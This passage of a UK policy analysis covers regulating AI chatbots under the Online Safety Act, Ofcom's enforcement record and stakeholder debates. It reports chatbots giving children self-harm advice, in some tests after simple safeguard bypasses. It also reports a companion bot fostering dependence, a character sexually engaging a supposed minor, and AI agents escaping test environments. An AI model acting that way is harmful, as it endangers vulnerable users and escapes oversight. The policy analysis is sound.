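| Ministers lay draft regulations | 28 weeks | Early May 2027 | September 2027, allowing for the summer recess |
| Parliament approves them and they come into force | About 10 weeks | Mid-July 2027 | Mid-November 2027 |
| Ofcom publishes guidance and codes | Almost 14 months | Mid-February 2028 | Early January 2029 |
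| Companies finish their first risk assessments | 3 months | Mid-May 2028 | Early April 2029 |

If ministers wait until December 2027 to lay the regulations, which would still keep their promise, the last date moves to summer 2029.

Ofcom will probably work faster this time because it has existing guidance to adapt and can start preparing before Parliament approves the regulations. The original Act required Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents, which Smith argues was always likely to take years. Ofcom told a Lords committee that it was "committed to finding ways to work faster".

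However, Ofcom has since taken longer to amend its codes than it took to write the first ones. It began consulting on additions in June 2025 and submitted the final amendments to the Secretary of State on 16 November 2026, according to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). Ofcom also has to finish implementing the original Act, which Woodhouse expects to take until mid-2027.

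Ofcom told the Lords committee that it must consult, gather robust evidence, consider human rights law and let companies respond to its decisions. Cutting these steps short could save months, but it would make the rules easier to challenge in court. Ofcom will also have less evidence about which measures work for chatbots than it had for social networks.

Ministers could avoid some of the delay by putting a start date in the regulations. They did this for the social media ban, which will begin less than six months after they laid the regulations. A fixed start date works better for a ban, because companies know what result they have to achieve. If duties to assess and reduce risk began before Ofcom had published its guidance, companies would have to guess what Ofcom would accept, and some might block lawful answers to be safe. Ministers could reduce this problem by starting the duty to assess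 risks first and delaying the duty to take measures until the codes are ready.

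## How Ofcom could enforce the duties

Ofcom would probably enforce the new duties on AI services with the powers it already uses against social networks and pornography sites. It can demand information, investigate, impose fines, and ask a court to cut off a service's income or block it. By October 2026 Ofcom had fined 11 providers more than £7 million under the Online Safety Act, but only two had paid. Some of those that hadn't paid had still added age checks or blocked British users. Enforcement is weakest against companies with no assets in Britain, and it may not reach AI models that people run on their own computers.

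### From a warning to a fine

Ofcom often tries to fix a problem informally first. GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold* lists warning letters, audits and direct talks among Ofcom's methods. *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's log of developments under the Act, reports that in April 2026 Ofcom raised concerns about how the file-sharing service Transfer.it dealt with the risk of child sexual abuse images. The company redid its risk assessment and began checking files against known abuse images, and by September Ofcom had decided to take no further action. A chatbot company that cooperated could expect similar treatment.

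A formal case usually goes through these steps:

1. Ofcom opens an investigation and gathers evidence, including through information notices, which are legally binding demands for documents or data.
2. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke its duties, it issues a provisional notice with its evidence and the action it proposes.
3. The company can reply. In recent cases Ofcom has allowed 20 working days.
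4. Ofcom makes a final decision, which can include a fine and further daily penalties until the company complies.
5. The company has at least 28 days to pay.

Information notices would be especially useful against chatbot companies, because outsiders cannot see private conversations or the results of a company's own tests. Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* explains that anyone who appears to have relevant information must comply with a notice. If a companion app ran on another company's model, Ofcom could therefore ask that company for its safety tests.

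A recent court ruling has strengthened Ofcom's power to demand information. In February 2026 Ofcom demanded detailed figures from Meta, TikTok and X on the posts they removed and the number of users who saw harmful content. X said answering would cost it millions of pounds. On 30 October the High Court rejected the companies' argument that the demands were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). An AI company would now find it harder to refuse a demand solely on the grounds that the data is expensive to collect.

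Ofcom can also test chatbots itself. In June 2026 it announced research into how they respond to prompts and what safety features they offer, according to Reed Smith.

### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the percentage sets the maximum only for companies with more than £180 million of such revenue.

Suppose the company behind Wren, the invented chatbot in the previous section, has qualifying revenue of £50 million a year. Ten per cent of that is £5 million, so the maximum fine would be the higher figure of £18 million, more than a third of its revenue. If its revenue were £3 billion, the maximum would be £300 million.

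Ofcom's actual fines have been much smaller, averaging about £640,000 per provider fined. But most of its early targets were small services, so this average is a poor guide to how much it would fine a large AI developer.

Meta is challenging the way Ofcom calculates revenue. Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports that Meta told the High Court Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude". Ofcom replied that it had "struck a careful balance", according to *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court had not ruled by the end of October. If Meta wins and ministers use the same formula for AI services, the largest AI companies could also face lower maximum fines.

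Ministers would still have to decide what counts as an AI company's qualifying revenue. A developer might sell chatbot subscriptions to the public and access to the same model to businesses, and counting both could greatly increase the maximum fine.

### Cutting off payments or blocking a service

If a company continues to break its duties, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order other businesses, such as payment companies, to stop serving the company, or order internet providers to block it in the UK. Losing payments could seriously threaten a companion app that depends on subscriptions, but would matter much less to a free service. Users can get round a block with a VPN.

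Oliver Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, explained several limits on these orders in a letter to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 6 October 2026. Ofcom cannot begin the process unless the service is still in breach. It therefore cannot seek an order just because a company has not paid a fine, or against a service that has blocked British users but could easily let them back in. Interim orders are faster, but in practice Ofcom needs about as much evidence for them as for full orders.

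Ofcom's case against a suicide discussion forum shows the effect of the first limit. It concerned illegal content, so it is closer to the planned chatbot duties than most of Ofcom's other cases. The forum's operator blocked UK visitors after Ofcom made a final decision against it. A very small number of existing users in Britain kept access, and others could use a VPN. Ofcom concluded in July 2026 that it should not seek a court order, and called the result "the fullest extent of what can currently be achieved" under the Act (Reed Smith).

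Griffiths suggested that Parliament let Ofcom seek orders over unpaid fines and against services that have only withdrawn from Britain. He also suggested letting Ofcom make a company take urgent action during an investigation, without going to court first. This power could be useful if a chatbot were repeatedly encouraging users to kill themselves, since an investigation takes months. But Ofcom might make a company restrict lawful conversations before proving any breach, so the power would need strict limits. Ministers might be able to make some of these changes for AI services under section 216A, but changing the rules for every service would need another law.

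### Cases against AI services

Apart from its investigation into X over Grok, Ofcom has taken formal action against at least two AI services. Both cases were about keeping children away from pornography.

#### Itai Tech

Itai Tech ran Undress.cc, a nudification site. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records the whole case:

- **9 May 2025:** Ofcom opens an investigation into the site's lack of age checks.
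- **24 June:** Ofcom sends an information notice. The company does not answer, so Ofcom adds this failure to the case.
- **17 September:** Ofcom issues its provisional notice, and the company then supplies the missing information.
- **20 November:** Ofcom fines the company £50,000 over age checks and £5,000 for not answering on time.
- **15 January 2026:** Ofcom closes the case, by which time the company has paid.

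The site became unavailable to UK users shortly after the investigation began. According to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*, Itai Tech had also applied to remove itself from the UK register of companies.

The Itai Tech case was a success for Ofcom in that Ofcom reached a final decision in just over six months and collected the whole fine. But the fine was for letting children see the images, and the decision did not help the women whose photographs people had altered. Checking users' ages would have been enough for Itai Tech to meet the duty that Ofcom enforced.

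The planned duties would let Ofcom ask what such a site does to prevent non-consensual images. Its operators could now also face prosecution for the new offence of supplying a generator of fake intimate images.

#### Novi

On 15 January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, which runs the AI companion site Joi.com. Ofcom was concerned that Novi lacked effective age checks and had not properly assessed whether children could use the site, according to its *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026). Joi.com had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK in late 2025, and about 6.5 million worldwide, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

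Novi then introduced age checks. Ofcom closed the case on 31 July without deciding whether Novi had broken the law, because taking action was no longer a priority (Reed Smith). The investigation may have prompted the age checks, but its outcome gives other companion apps little guidance on what the law requires.

Ofcom applied the rules for user-to-user services in this case, so it apparently thought Joi.com was one. If so, Novi already had illegal content duties too, but Ofcom did not investigate whether it met them.

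Both cases were simpler than most under the new duties would be, because an investigator can visit a site and see whether it asks for proof of age. To decide whether a chatbot's safeguards against encouraging suicide are proportionate, Ofcom would need test results, details of the company's other options and perhaps expert evidence. Such cases would probably take longer than six months. The investigation into X, which does concern illegal content, had produced no provisional notice after almost eleven months.

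### Fines set and fines paid

Ofcom opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps between March and October 2025 (Ofcom, 2025). A year later, its investigations had covered more than 100 services (GRC Report). By 6 October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers. Griffiths told the Lords committee that only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000. That is less than 2% of the amount Ofcom had imposed.

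The share of Ofcom's fines that providers have paid has hardly changed since earlier in 2026, when LBC reported that Itai Tech's £55,000 was the only payment out of about £3 million in fines. The other provider to pay was First Time Videos, a pornography company that Ofcom fined £80,000.

Companies sometimes change their services without paying. After Ofcom fined AVS, which runs pornography sites, the company added age checks to all its sites under investigation, according to Ofcom's *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* (2025). It then missed the deadline to pay (MLex's *Porn company AVS fails to pay UK online safety fine* (2026)). Xgroovy, a pornography site, introduced an age check and later blocked UK visitors. Ofcom took almost a year to fine it.

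The American message board 4chan has refused to cooperate with Ofcom. Ofcom fined it £450,000 in March 2026 for lacking age checks, according to RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act*. 4chan's lawyer answered a renewed demand for payment with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*, which puts the total fines at £520,000.

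| Provider | Total fine | Paid by 6 October 2026 | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech | £55,000 | Yes | Blocked UK users |
| First Time Videos | £80,000 | Yes | Blocked UK users |
| AVS | £1.05 million, plus daily penalties | No | Added age checks |
| Xgroovy | £730,000, plus possible daily penalties | No, though the fine was only about a month old | Added an age check, then blocked UK users |
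| 4chan | £520,000 | No | Refused to comply |

On 20 October Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, gave MPs a similar account. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that, of the nine providers that had not paid, four had blocked UK users and three had changed nothing.

Unpaid fines are a poor measure of whether Ofcom protects people in Britain, because a service that blocks British users no longer poses much risk to them. But blocking also prevents lawful uses. Losing those may matter little with a nudification site, but much more if a useful chatbot left Britain to avoid the cost of complying.

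Ofcom should find it easier to collect fines from large AI companies. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026). Ofcom can sometimes hold another company in the same group liable too, which could help if an American parent ran the chatbot and a British subsidiary owned the assets. A large company also has more to lose if British customers can no longer pay it.

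Small companion apps could be much harder to pursue, because some may have no British assets and their owners can be difficult to identify. For example, a BBC investigation linked AVS's sites to an address in Belize that many companies use without having offices there. The BBC also asked whether AVS knew that Ofcom had fined it (Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom fines adult website provider* (2025)).

### Whether Ofcom is too slow and cautious

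On 3 November 2026 the Lords committee heard from several people who had helped shape the Act. Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, said it "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Damian Collins, who chaired the committee of MPs and peers that examined the draft bill, accused Ofcom of reading the illegal content duties too narrowly. He said Ofcom had told peers that companies do not have to search proactively for illegal content, although section 10 requires measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds.

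This disagreement would matter a lot for chatbots, because people who ask for illegal images are unlikely to report them. If Ofcom let chatbot companies wait for complaints, the duties would achieve little. Ministers could prevent this by stating in the regulations that companies must look for failures themselves.

Critics also cite Ofcom's own research. In October 2026, Ofcom reported that most children had seen harmful content online within a four-week period. Exposure had not changed significantly in the nine months after the Act's child protection duties began, which Ofcom called "concerning" (Reed Smith).

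The finding is disappointing, but it does not show that the Act has failed, because children might have seen even more harmful content without it. Wright similarly told the committee that a lack of change might mean the Act was only just keeping up with new harms. The research also covers legal but harmful content, so it is weak evidence about the illegal content duties. The law professor Lorna Woods told peers that enforcement was only beginning and that it was hard to judge how well the system worked.

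The government has also complained about delays. In November 2025, Kendall expressed "deep disappointment" to Ofcom that extra duties on some of the most widely used services would start later than planned (DSIT, *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, 2025).

Ofcom told its critics that its legal duties, such as hearing from companies before it decides, limit its pace. These duties can slow individual cases as well as the writing of codes. In February 2026, for example, Ofcom provisionally found that Im.ge, an image-hosting service, had not properly assessed its risk of illegal content. The company then submitted an assessment, so Ofcom had to withdraw its notice and consider the assessment. In July it issued a revised notice on the grounds that the assessment was inadequate, and the company could reply again (Reed Smith).

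A chatbot company could delay a decision in the same way, especially if it replaced its model during the investigation. But companies should have a chance to correct Ofcom's mistakes, and a court might overturn a rushed decision.

Ofcom's legal duties explain its choice of targets less convincingly. It opened its first formal investigation into Meta under the Act only in October 2026, more than a year and a half after the illegal content duties began (The Straits Times). Griffiths told peers that Ofcom had concentrated on smaller services because they posed particular risks. That was a reasonable place to start, but many of those services were abroad, which partly explains why Ofcom has collected so little money. If it took the same approach to AI, it might spend its first year pursuing obscure companion apps rather than the few large chatbots that millions of people use.

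### American objections to Ofcom's reach

Ofcom says companies that serve people in Britain must follow British law, even if they are based abroad. Some American companies and politicians object that this lets a British regulator control speech that is lawful in the United States.

4chan raised this objection when it sued Ofcom in Washington, DC, in 2025. The court has since dismissed the case, but the judge added remarks that could help 4chan if Ofcom ever tried to collect its fine in America. Preston Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer and so not a neutral source, quotes them at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026).

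The judge noted that American courts "generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the United States Constitution". A court might also refuse to enforce a judgment that imposed a punishment, even if it did not violate the Constitution. Byrne acknowledges that these remarks were not part of the decision, so they do not bind other courts. The constitutional point also applies only if 4chan is right about its free speech rights, which the judge did not decide.

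Dawes accepted on 20 October that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, there would be a point at which "we won't be able to recover that money". She was talking about collecting fines, so Byrne goes too far in calling this an admission of defeat. Ofcom could still ask a British court to have 4chan blocked in Britain, and Byrne accepts that the UK has a sovereign right to do this. He also writes that Ofcom has sent what he calls "censorship orders" to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. Open defiance therefore appears to be rare, though some of the others may have ignored Ofcom.

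The American objection is strongest for a free website that British people can visit but that has no staff, property or customers in Britain. It is weaker for a chatbot company that sells subscriptions to people in Britain, since it has chosen to do business there and could stop. An American court would probably also be less sympathetic to a company that Ofcom had fined for letting users make child abuse images than to one fined over a chatbot's written opinions. But the judge's remark about punishments could apply to either fine.

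The US Congress could make enforcement harder. According to Byrne, two bills before it in October 2026, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them in federal court. If either passed, an American AI company might be able to sue Ofcom for ordering it to change its chatbot, even if Ofcom never tried to collect a fine in the United States.

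### Models that people download

Some developers publish their AI models for anyone to download. Users can then run them offline and can often remove the safeguards with further training. Section 216A probably does not cover this private use. Even if it did, Ofcom would have no company operating the model to investigate and no website to block.

Ministers could instead try to regulate the businesses involved before or after the download:

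| Who is involved | How the law might apply |
|---|---|
| A company that offers a downloaded model to others through a website or app | It provides an AI service, so ministers could give it the same duties as any other chatbot company |
| A site from which people download models | It may already be a user-to-user service if users upload the models |
| The developer that published the model | Unclear if it only releases files and does not run a service |
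| A person using the model at home | No duties under the Online Safety Act, but the criminal law applies |

Regulating the first group should be fairly straightforward. Many small image generators and companion apps could use free models, and Ofcom could act against these services without regulating the models' original developers.

The duties would be harder to enforce against download sites, where users share model files, because the Act's definition of illegal content refers to words, images, speech and sounds, and a model file is none of these in the ordinary sense. Ministers could require these sites to remove models built to produce child sexual abuse images. Possessing such a model will be illegal once the new offence is in force. This requirement would be much narrower than making a site like Hugging Face assess everything that every model might produce, which Rei-Anderson warned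 against.

Duties on the original developers could prevent more harm, but they would have to apply before release, because a developer cannot check the output of a model running on someone else's computer or make the user install a safer version. A developer can remove abuse images from the training data, although users may later be able to give the model the ability to generate them. A developer abroad could also ignore the rules, and blocking a download site would not delete the copies people already had.

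The remaining deterrent for home users is prosecution, since the offences of creating illegal images apply whatever software someone uses. But police might discover the offence only if the user shared the image or if officers searched the computer for another reason.

Regulating online services would prevent some harm, even though a determined offender could switch to a downloaded model. Many people who used Grok to digitally undress others in January probably would not have bothered to install one.

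## What companies, child-safety groups and civil-liberties groups want

The trade body techUK accepts that more chatbots should have duties under the Online Safety Act, but wants any new rules to cover few services. Child-safety groups welcomed the plan in February 2026 and have since asked for much more, because a chatbot can harm someone without producing anything illegal. Many of them want companies to prove that a chatbot is safe before children can use it. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, is more worried about age checks, privacy and lawful speech. None of these groups defends illegal content, but they disagree about legal but harmful conversations, whether companies should have to prove that their chatbots are safe, and how closely companies should watch their users.

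### The narrow rules that techUK wants

In May 2026, techUK called extending the Act's duties to more chatbots "in principle, reasonable". It asked the government to limit new AI obligations to companion services, and to exclude AI features built into other products. It proposed three questions for deciding which services to cover:

- Does the service encourage strong emotional attachment?
- Does it personalise its answers in ways that deepen dependence?
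- Do children use it in a setting where they are already vulnerable?

Under this test, the duties would apply to a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner but probably not to a tutoring tool on a school platform. techUK pointed to the Department for Education's standards for AI tutors as a model. Under those standards, developers should not make a tutor seem human or design it to manipulate pupils, and they should have robust procedures for protecting children.

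techUK was responding to the consultation on children's online lives, and its questions suit the risk of emotional dependence. They would be a poor way to decide who has illegal content duties. An image generator may encourage no attachment at all and still produce child sexual abuse images. The December proposals cover image, video and audio generators as well as chatbots, so they already go well beyond what techUK asked for. Ministers could still meet part of its request by exempting low-risk features such as a shop's customer assistant.

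The government's approach is close to techUK's on two other points. techUK prefers risk assessments overseen by Ofcom to fixed bans on particular features, and the planned duties start with a risk assessment. techUK also accepts that some intervention is justified when a platform's whole design aims to keep children online for very long periods. It said this about platforms in general, but it would also apply to a companion app that earns more from longer conversations.

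Owen Bennett, a former head of international online safety at Ofcom, suggested in April that large companies might accept this much because they see online safety as a cost of doing business. He told Tech Policy Press that they fight much harder over competition law because more money is at stake. His explanation applies less well to small companion apps, whose income may depend on the features that regulators want to restrict.

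### What companies have changed in their products

Individual companies may not share their trade body's position, and their own safeguards also suggest what they will accept. xAI restricted Grok's public image editing only after the outcry in January, and Musk called the British response an excuse for censorship. Meta has fought Ofcom in court over fines and demands for information, though neither case was about chatbots.

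OpenAI has introduced ChatGPT for Teens and promised to notify parents when a child seems to be in crisis, add safeguards around suicide and self-harm, and make the chatbot less likely to foster emotional dependence. Two American campaign groups tested these protections in autumn 2026 and found them inadequate.

Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, judged ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes another test, in which researchers from a nonprofit that the article calls the Center for Countering Digital Harm posed as children. They classed 41% of ChatGPT's responses as harmful, and 82% when they used simple tricks to get round its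 safeguards. ChatGPT suggested ways to self-harm, named drugs that induce vomiting and wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a supposed 13-year-old.

The researchers chose risky subjects, so the 41% figure doesn't measure how often children's ordinary conversations are harmful. The group also campaigns for regulation and decided for itself what counted as harm. Its report that parents received almost none of the promised alerts is harder to dismiss, because whether an alert arrived is not a matter of judgment. The result was less extreme in a smaller test, where two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately dangerous conversations, according to *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post by Brinsa on a blog about chatbot failures.

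These tests support the case for legal duties even if a company intends to keep its promises. OpenAI can currently change or drop a safeguard without asking anyone in Britain. Under the December plan, a regulator could demand OpenAI's test results and require it to fix the failures, but only where the risk involved illegal content or priority offences.

### What child-safety groups asked for

When the government announced its plan in February, its press release included statements from the NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation. Chris Sherwood, the NSPCC's chief executive, welcomed the promise to act quickly. He said much of the package was what the charity had called for, including an end to addictive design and AI tools doing more to stop harmful content at its source. He thought these measures, if delivered quickly, would protect children far better than a blanket ban on social media for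 under-16s (UK government).

Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation expected safety improvements "within months", including action against high-risk chatbots. He also asked Starmer for a new Online Safety Act that would make product safety and children's wellbeing "the cost of doing business in the UK". Nearly ten months later, the government has banned tools built to make fake intimate images, but chatbot companies still have no new duties under the Online Safety Act.

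Campaigners became more critical once they saw the government's amendment in March. The 31 organisations and individuals who urged Parliament to reject it wanted Baroness Kidron's proposed criminal offences instead. In an LBC opinion piece supported by 43 other organisations, the Online Safety Act Network similarly argued that companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI, and their executives, should be criminally liable if they failed to assess and reduce their chatbots' risks. Its main reason was that social media companies, it said, had put profit before safety for years.

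Just before the Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent, campaigners also set out what they wanted from any new law on children. *A Joint Statement of Principles for Furthering the Protection of Children Online* (2026) proposed making safety "the price for access to children". A service would have to prove that it met minimum legal standards for safe design and open data. If only one part failed, children could lose access to just that part. The principle would apply to social media and other digital services, so children could lose a chatbot's role-play feature if it failed the standards but still use the chatbot for homework help.

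The Internet Watch Foundation has more to gain from the government's plan than most of these groups, because the images it works to remove are illegal. It also supplies data to technology companies and the police, according to its *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (2026). This data does little against newly generated images, so the foundation has its own reason to want safer models.

In June, the Internet Watch Foundation (2026) published joint recommendations from organisations that work against child sexual abuse. The organisations called for regulation of chatbots and companion services, products that are safe by design, and changes to the Act to stop unsafe products from reaching the market. They also wanted existing duties to cover every high-risk platform, whatever its size. techUK agrees on that last point, saying that some of the most harmful online spaces are not the largest, so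 exempting small companion apps would disappoint both.

### Harm without a crime

The planned duties would cover risks to children only where they involved illegal content or certain crimes. Press coverage in February may have led parents to expect more. Booth (2026), in *Starmer to extend online safety rules to AI chatbots after Grok scandal*, reported that makers of chatbots "that put children at risk" would face massive fines or blocking.

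Suppose a lonely 14-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every night and tells it that her friends don't understand her. The chatbot agrees, says it understands her better than they do, and asks her to stay whenever she tries to leave. After a few months she has stopped seeing her friends. Probably none of these messages is a crime, so even a filter that caught all illegal content would not have blocked them.

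On 16 April, a peer criticised the government for leaving out "coercive designs that mimic human relationships" (Parallel Parliament). The peer wanted companies to assess such risks before harm occurred, instead of waiting for a progress report that would "protect absolutely no one today".

Harmful advice is less clear-cut. ChatGPT's goodbye letter could perhaps count as assisting suicide if a person had written it with that intention. A list of drugs that induce vomiting is probably legal in most circumstances, though it could be very dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder. Campaigners therefore face two gaps in the law. Some harmful replies would be legal whoever wrote them, and others would be crimes only if a person had intended the harm. Ministers could close the second gap by changing the test of intent, but the list of drugs would probably still be legal.

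Lorna Woods told Tech Policy Press that the plan is "a partial solution", which she blames on the choice of bill. A rule about chatbots had to relate to illegal activity to fit into the Crime and Policing Bill, but the problems with chatbots also include mental health and addiction.

The government has a reasonable answer on children. It can use a separate power to restrict children's access to particular features, and it has promised regular breaks and a ban on sexual chatbots for under-18s. But these measures do not cover adults, and Ofcom found in November that adults are also turning to chatbots for companionship. A man of 30 could become as isolated as the girl in the example, and neither set of plans would require the company to intervene.

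There is also a good argument for limiting the duties to crime, because Parliament has already debated and defined criminal offences, whereas "emotional dependence" has no settled legal meaning. A rule against it might cover a chatbot that simply responds kindly to an elderly widower who enjoys talking to it. Campaigners would reply that regulators can look at specific features, such as messages that make users feel guilty for leaving. That is more practical than judging how attached each user has become.

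### Proof of safety before release

Many campaigners want the law to require chatbot makers to show that their products are safe before selling them, as makers of toys and medicines must. In April, the Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage argued in the Commons for keeping harmful AI products off the market and asked why the government would not support Kidron's amendment. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, agreed that there was a "need for safety by design" but defended the government's own power to extend the Act (Parallel Parliament).

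The planned duties would already make companies assess risks in advance. Under the existing Act, a company makes its own assessment, decides whether the result is good enough, and can launch without Ofcom's approval, though Ofcom may investigate later. The strictest version of the product approach would prevent a company from launching without satisfactory evidence.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator decided that Wren, the invented chatbot from an earlier section, could encourage suicide in no more than one in 10,000 conversations with suicidal users. The company would have to run about 30,000 simulated conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that Wren met the limit. If it found one failure, it would have to run more tests or improve the model. If Wren only just met the limit and had 50,000 such conversations a month, it would still encourage suicide about five times a month.

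Software can simulate most of those conversations, so a large developer could probably afford the tests. The harder problem is that simulated users may not behave like real ones, particularly over weeks of conversation. A developer may also change a chatbot every few weeks, whereas a toy stays much the same after someone buys it. Requiring approval for every update could delay safety improvements as well as new features.

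The idea gained support from MPs in November 2026, though for different reasons. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) examined the most capable AI models and listed ten gaps in regulation. The missing measures included evidence of safety before release, independent checks on companies' claims, compulsory incident reporting, and a power to stop dangerous systems. The committee cited recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

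Its report is about frontier AI as a whole, so it is not an endorsement of the campaigners' plans for children's chatbots. The two proposals could use some of the same regulatory processes, since the most popular chatbots run on very capable models. But a test of whether a model can hack a computer does not measure whether it will discourage a teenager from seeing her friends. A companion app may also run on a small, cheap model that a law on frontier AI would not cover.

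The Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard a related argument that month. Woods said that making companies examine what they are developing helps a law keep up with new technology. Jeremy Wright, who oversaw the original proposals as culture secretary, said he had rejected a list of dos and don'ts because he thought it would be out of date almost as soon as it was written. A fixed set of safety tests could become outdated in the same way.

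Woods also opposed replacing the current system with an entirely new one, because companies would have less reason to comply with rules that were about to disappear and the new rules would take time to write. Her objection applies to Burrows's call for a new Act if he meant starting again, but not if Parliament kept the existing duties and added a requirement for evidence before release. It would be difficult to use section 216A to add that requirement for anything beyond illegal content and priority offences.

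Some US states are instead trying to hold companies responsible through lawsuits. In November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering children and misleading parents about how safe ChatGPT was. Oregon and Virginia also sued over sexualised images of children made with Grok, Newsroom America reports. A lawsuit can cover harm that no regulator foresaw, but it usually begins after someone has been hurt.

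### Privacy and lawful speech

The Open Rights Group responded in February to the whole package, including the chatbot duties. Its Big Tech programme manager, James Baker, accused the government of chasing one problem after another. The group mainly warned that millions of people might have to prove their age through companies that no dedicated regulator oversees, and hand over more biometric data, such as face scans (CADE Project's *Open Rights Group warns of unregulated age verification*).

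That objection applies mainly to the plans for children. Illegal content duties protect users of every age, so a company could meet most of them without knowing how old its users are. Open Rights Group's wider criticism of the Act is more relevant to these duties. Its *Briefing*, written for a parliamentary debate on a petition about the Act, supports "sensible measures to protect children online" but argues that the Act is already damaging privacy, cybersecurity and free expression. It says that some small sites have closed because they feared they could not comply, and that platforms have censored the wrong posts.

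A small chatbot company might likewise leave Britain or refuse many lawful requests, unless ministers exempt low-risk services. The group is right that a law can restrict lawful speech without banning any of it.

Private conversations are a harder problem, and the government and privacy advocates approach them from opposite views. Ian Murray, the online safety minister, said in December that parents shouldn't have to wonder what a chatbot is saying "behind a closed door" (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport). But someone with an embarrassing illness or a violent partner may turn to a chatbot because the conversation is private.

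How much privacy users would lose depends on what a company does to meet its duties:

| What the company does | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|
| Tests the chatbot with simulated users | None for real users |
| Uses software to check each reply, without keeping the result | Small, because software already processes the conversation to produce the reply |
| Stores conversations and searches them for signs of crime | Much greater, because the records could leak or serve other purposes |
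| Has staff read conversations that the software flags | Greater still, especially if most flags are mistakes |
| Tells parents or the police | Greatest for the person concerned, though it could save a life |

Scanning messages between two friends adds an observer to their conversation, but a chatbot company's software already has to process what the user writes. Privacy advocates therefore have a stronger case against storing and reading conversations than against all automatic checks. If ministers copied the Act's existing privacy duties into the chatbot rules, Ofcom would have grounds to object when a company monitored more than it needed to, but the duties would not set an absolute limit on monitoring.

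Damian Collins told the Lords committee that Canada's new Safe Social Media Act expressly says companies have no obligation to scan proactively, unlike the British Act as he reads it. In the chatbot regulations, ministers could compromise by requiring companies to test their models and check new images, while stating that they need not store or search old conversations.

Character.AI's reported bankruptcy shows the risk of storing users' conversations. According to Brinsa, one prospective buyer is willing to pay $10 million for assets including the app and the records of those conversations, but the sale depends on transferring the records without asking users for new permission. If that is right, a teenager's private conversations could go to a company she has never heard of. A rule that made chatbot companies keep more conversations for safety reasons would also increase the amount of personal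 data they could sell or lose.

Brinsa found an argument for stronger safety rules in the same bankruptcy case. A researcher posing as a 12-year-old had a sexual exchange with a Character.AI character that claimed to be 21. The conversation should never have begun, but the company's filter blocked only one message, and the character then suggested moving to a private chat. Better testing could have exposed the fault without anyone reading a real child's chats, so testing before release should appeal to privacy advocates as well as child-safety groups.

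In *Online Safety Act 2.0* (2026), Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, criticises "free speech absolutism" that treats every online restriction as objectionable. He asks whether online content always has the same value as speech elsewhere, and complains that hardly anyone has worked out an answer. He also suspects that rules for children alone can be a way of avoiding the question. If limits on chatbots protect a 15-year-old from radicalisation, there has to be a reason not to protect a young adult in the same way.

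His criticism does not fit the Open Rights Group well, because the group accepts some restrictions. It also does not settle what adults should be able to ask a chatbot. A company often cannot tell whether a long conversation about a terrorist group is essential research for the user or worthless to them.

### Disagreements about facts and values

The groups agree on several points. techUK and the child-safety groups both want rules for companion chatbots and think regulation should depend more on a service's risk than its size. The NSPCC, techUK and the Open Rights Group have all criticised blunt age restrictions or the checks they require, though for different reasons. Child-safety campaigners and civil-liberties groups both dislike how much section 216A leaves to ministers.

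Better evidence could narrow most of the remaining disagreements, but each also involves a choice about values.

| Disagreement | What evidence could show | What evidence cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to regulate emotional dependence | Whether chatbots make people lonelier, and which features are responsible | Whether adults should be free to rely on a chatbot if they want to |
| Whether to require proof of safety before release | Whether tests predict what happens to real users | What failure rate is acceptable, and how long useful services should wait |
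| How much to monitor conversations | How many crimes or suicides monitoring prevents, and how often it is wrong | How much privacy people should give up for that protection |
| Whether to alert parents | Whether alerts arrive and lead to help | When a teenager has a right to keep a secret from her parents |
| Whether to cover only companion services | Which kinds of service produce the most harm | Whether everyone should have the same protection, even on low-risk services |

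Companies hold much of the missing evidence. They can measure how often their chatbots fail, how many lawful requests the chatbots refuse and how users' habits change. Ofcom could demand much of this information once it regulates standalone chatbots, and the joint principles from April would make openness about data a condition of serving children. Publishing anonymised results would help all sides.

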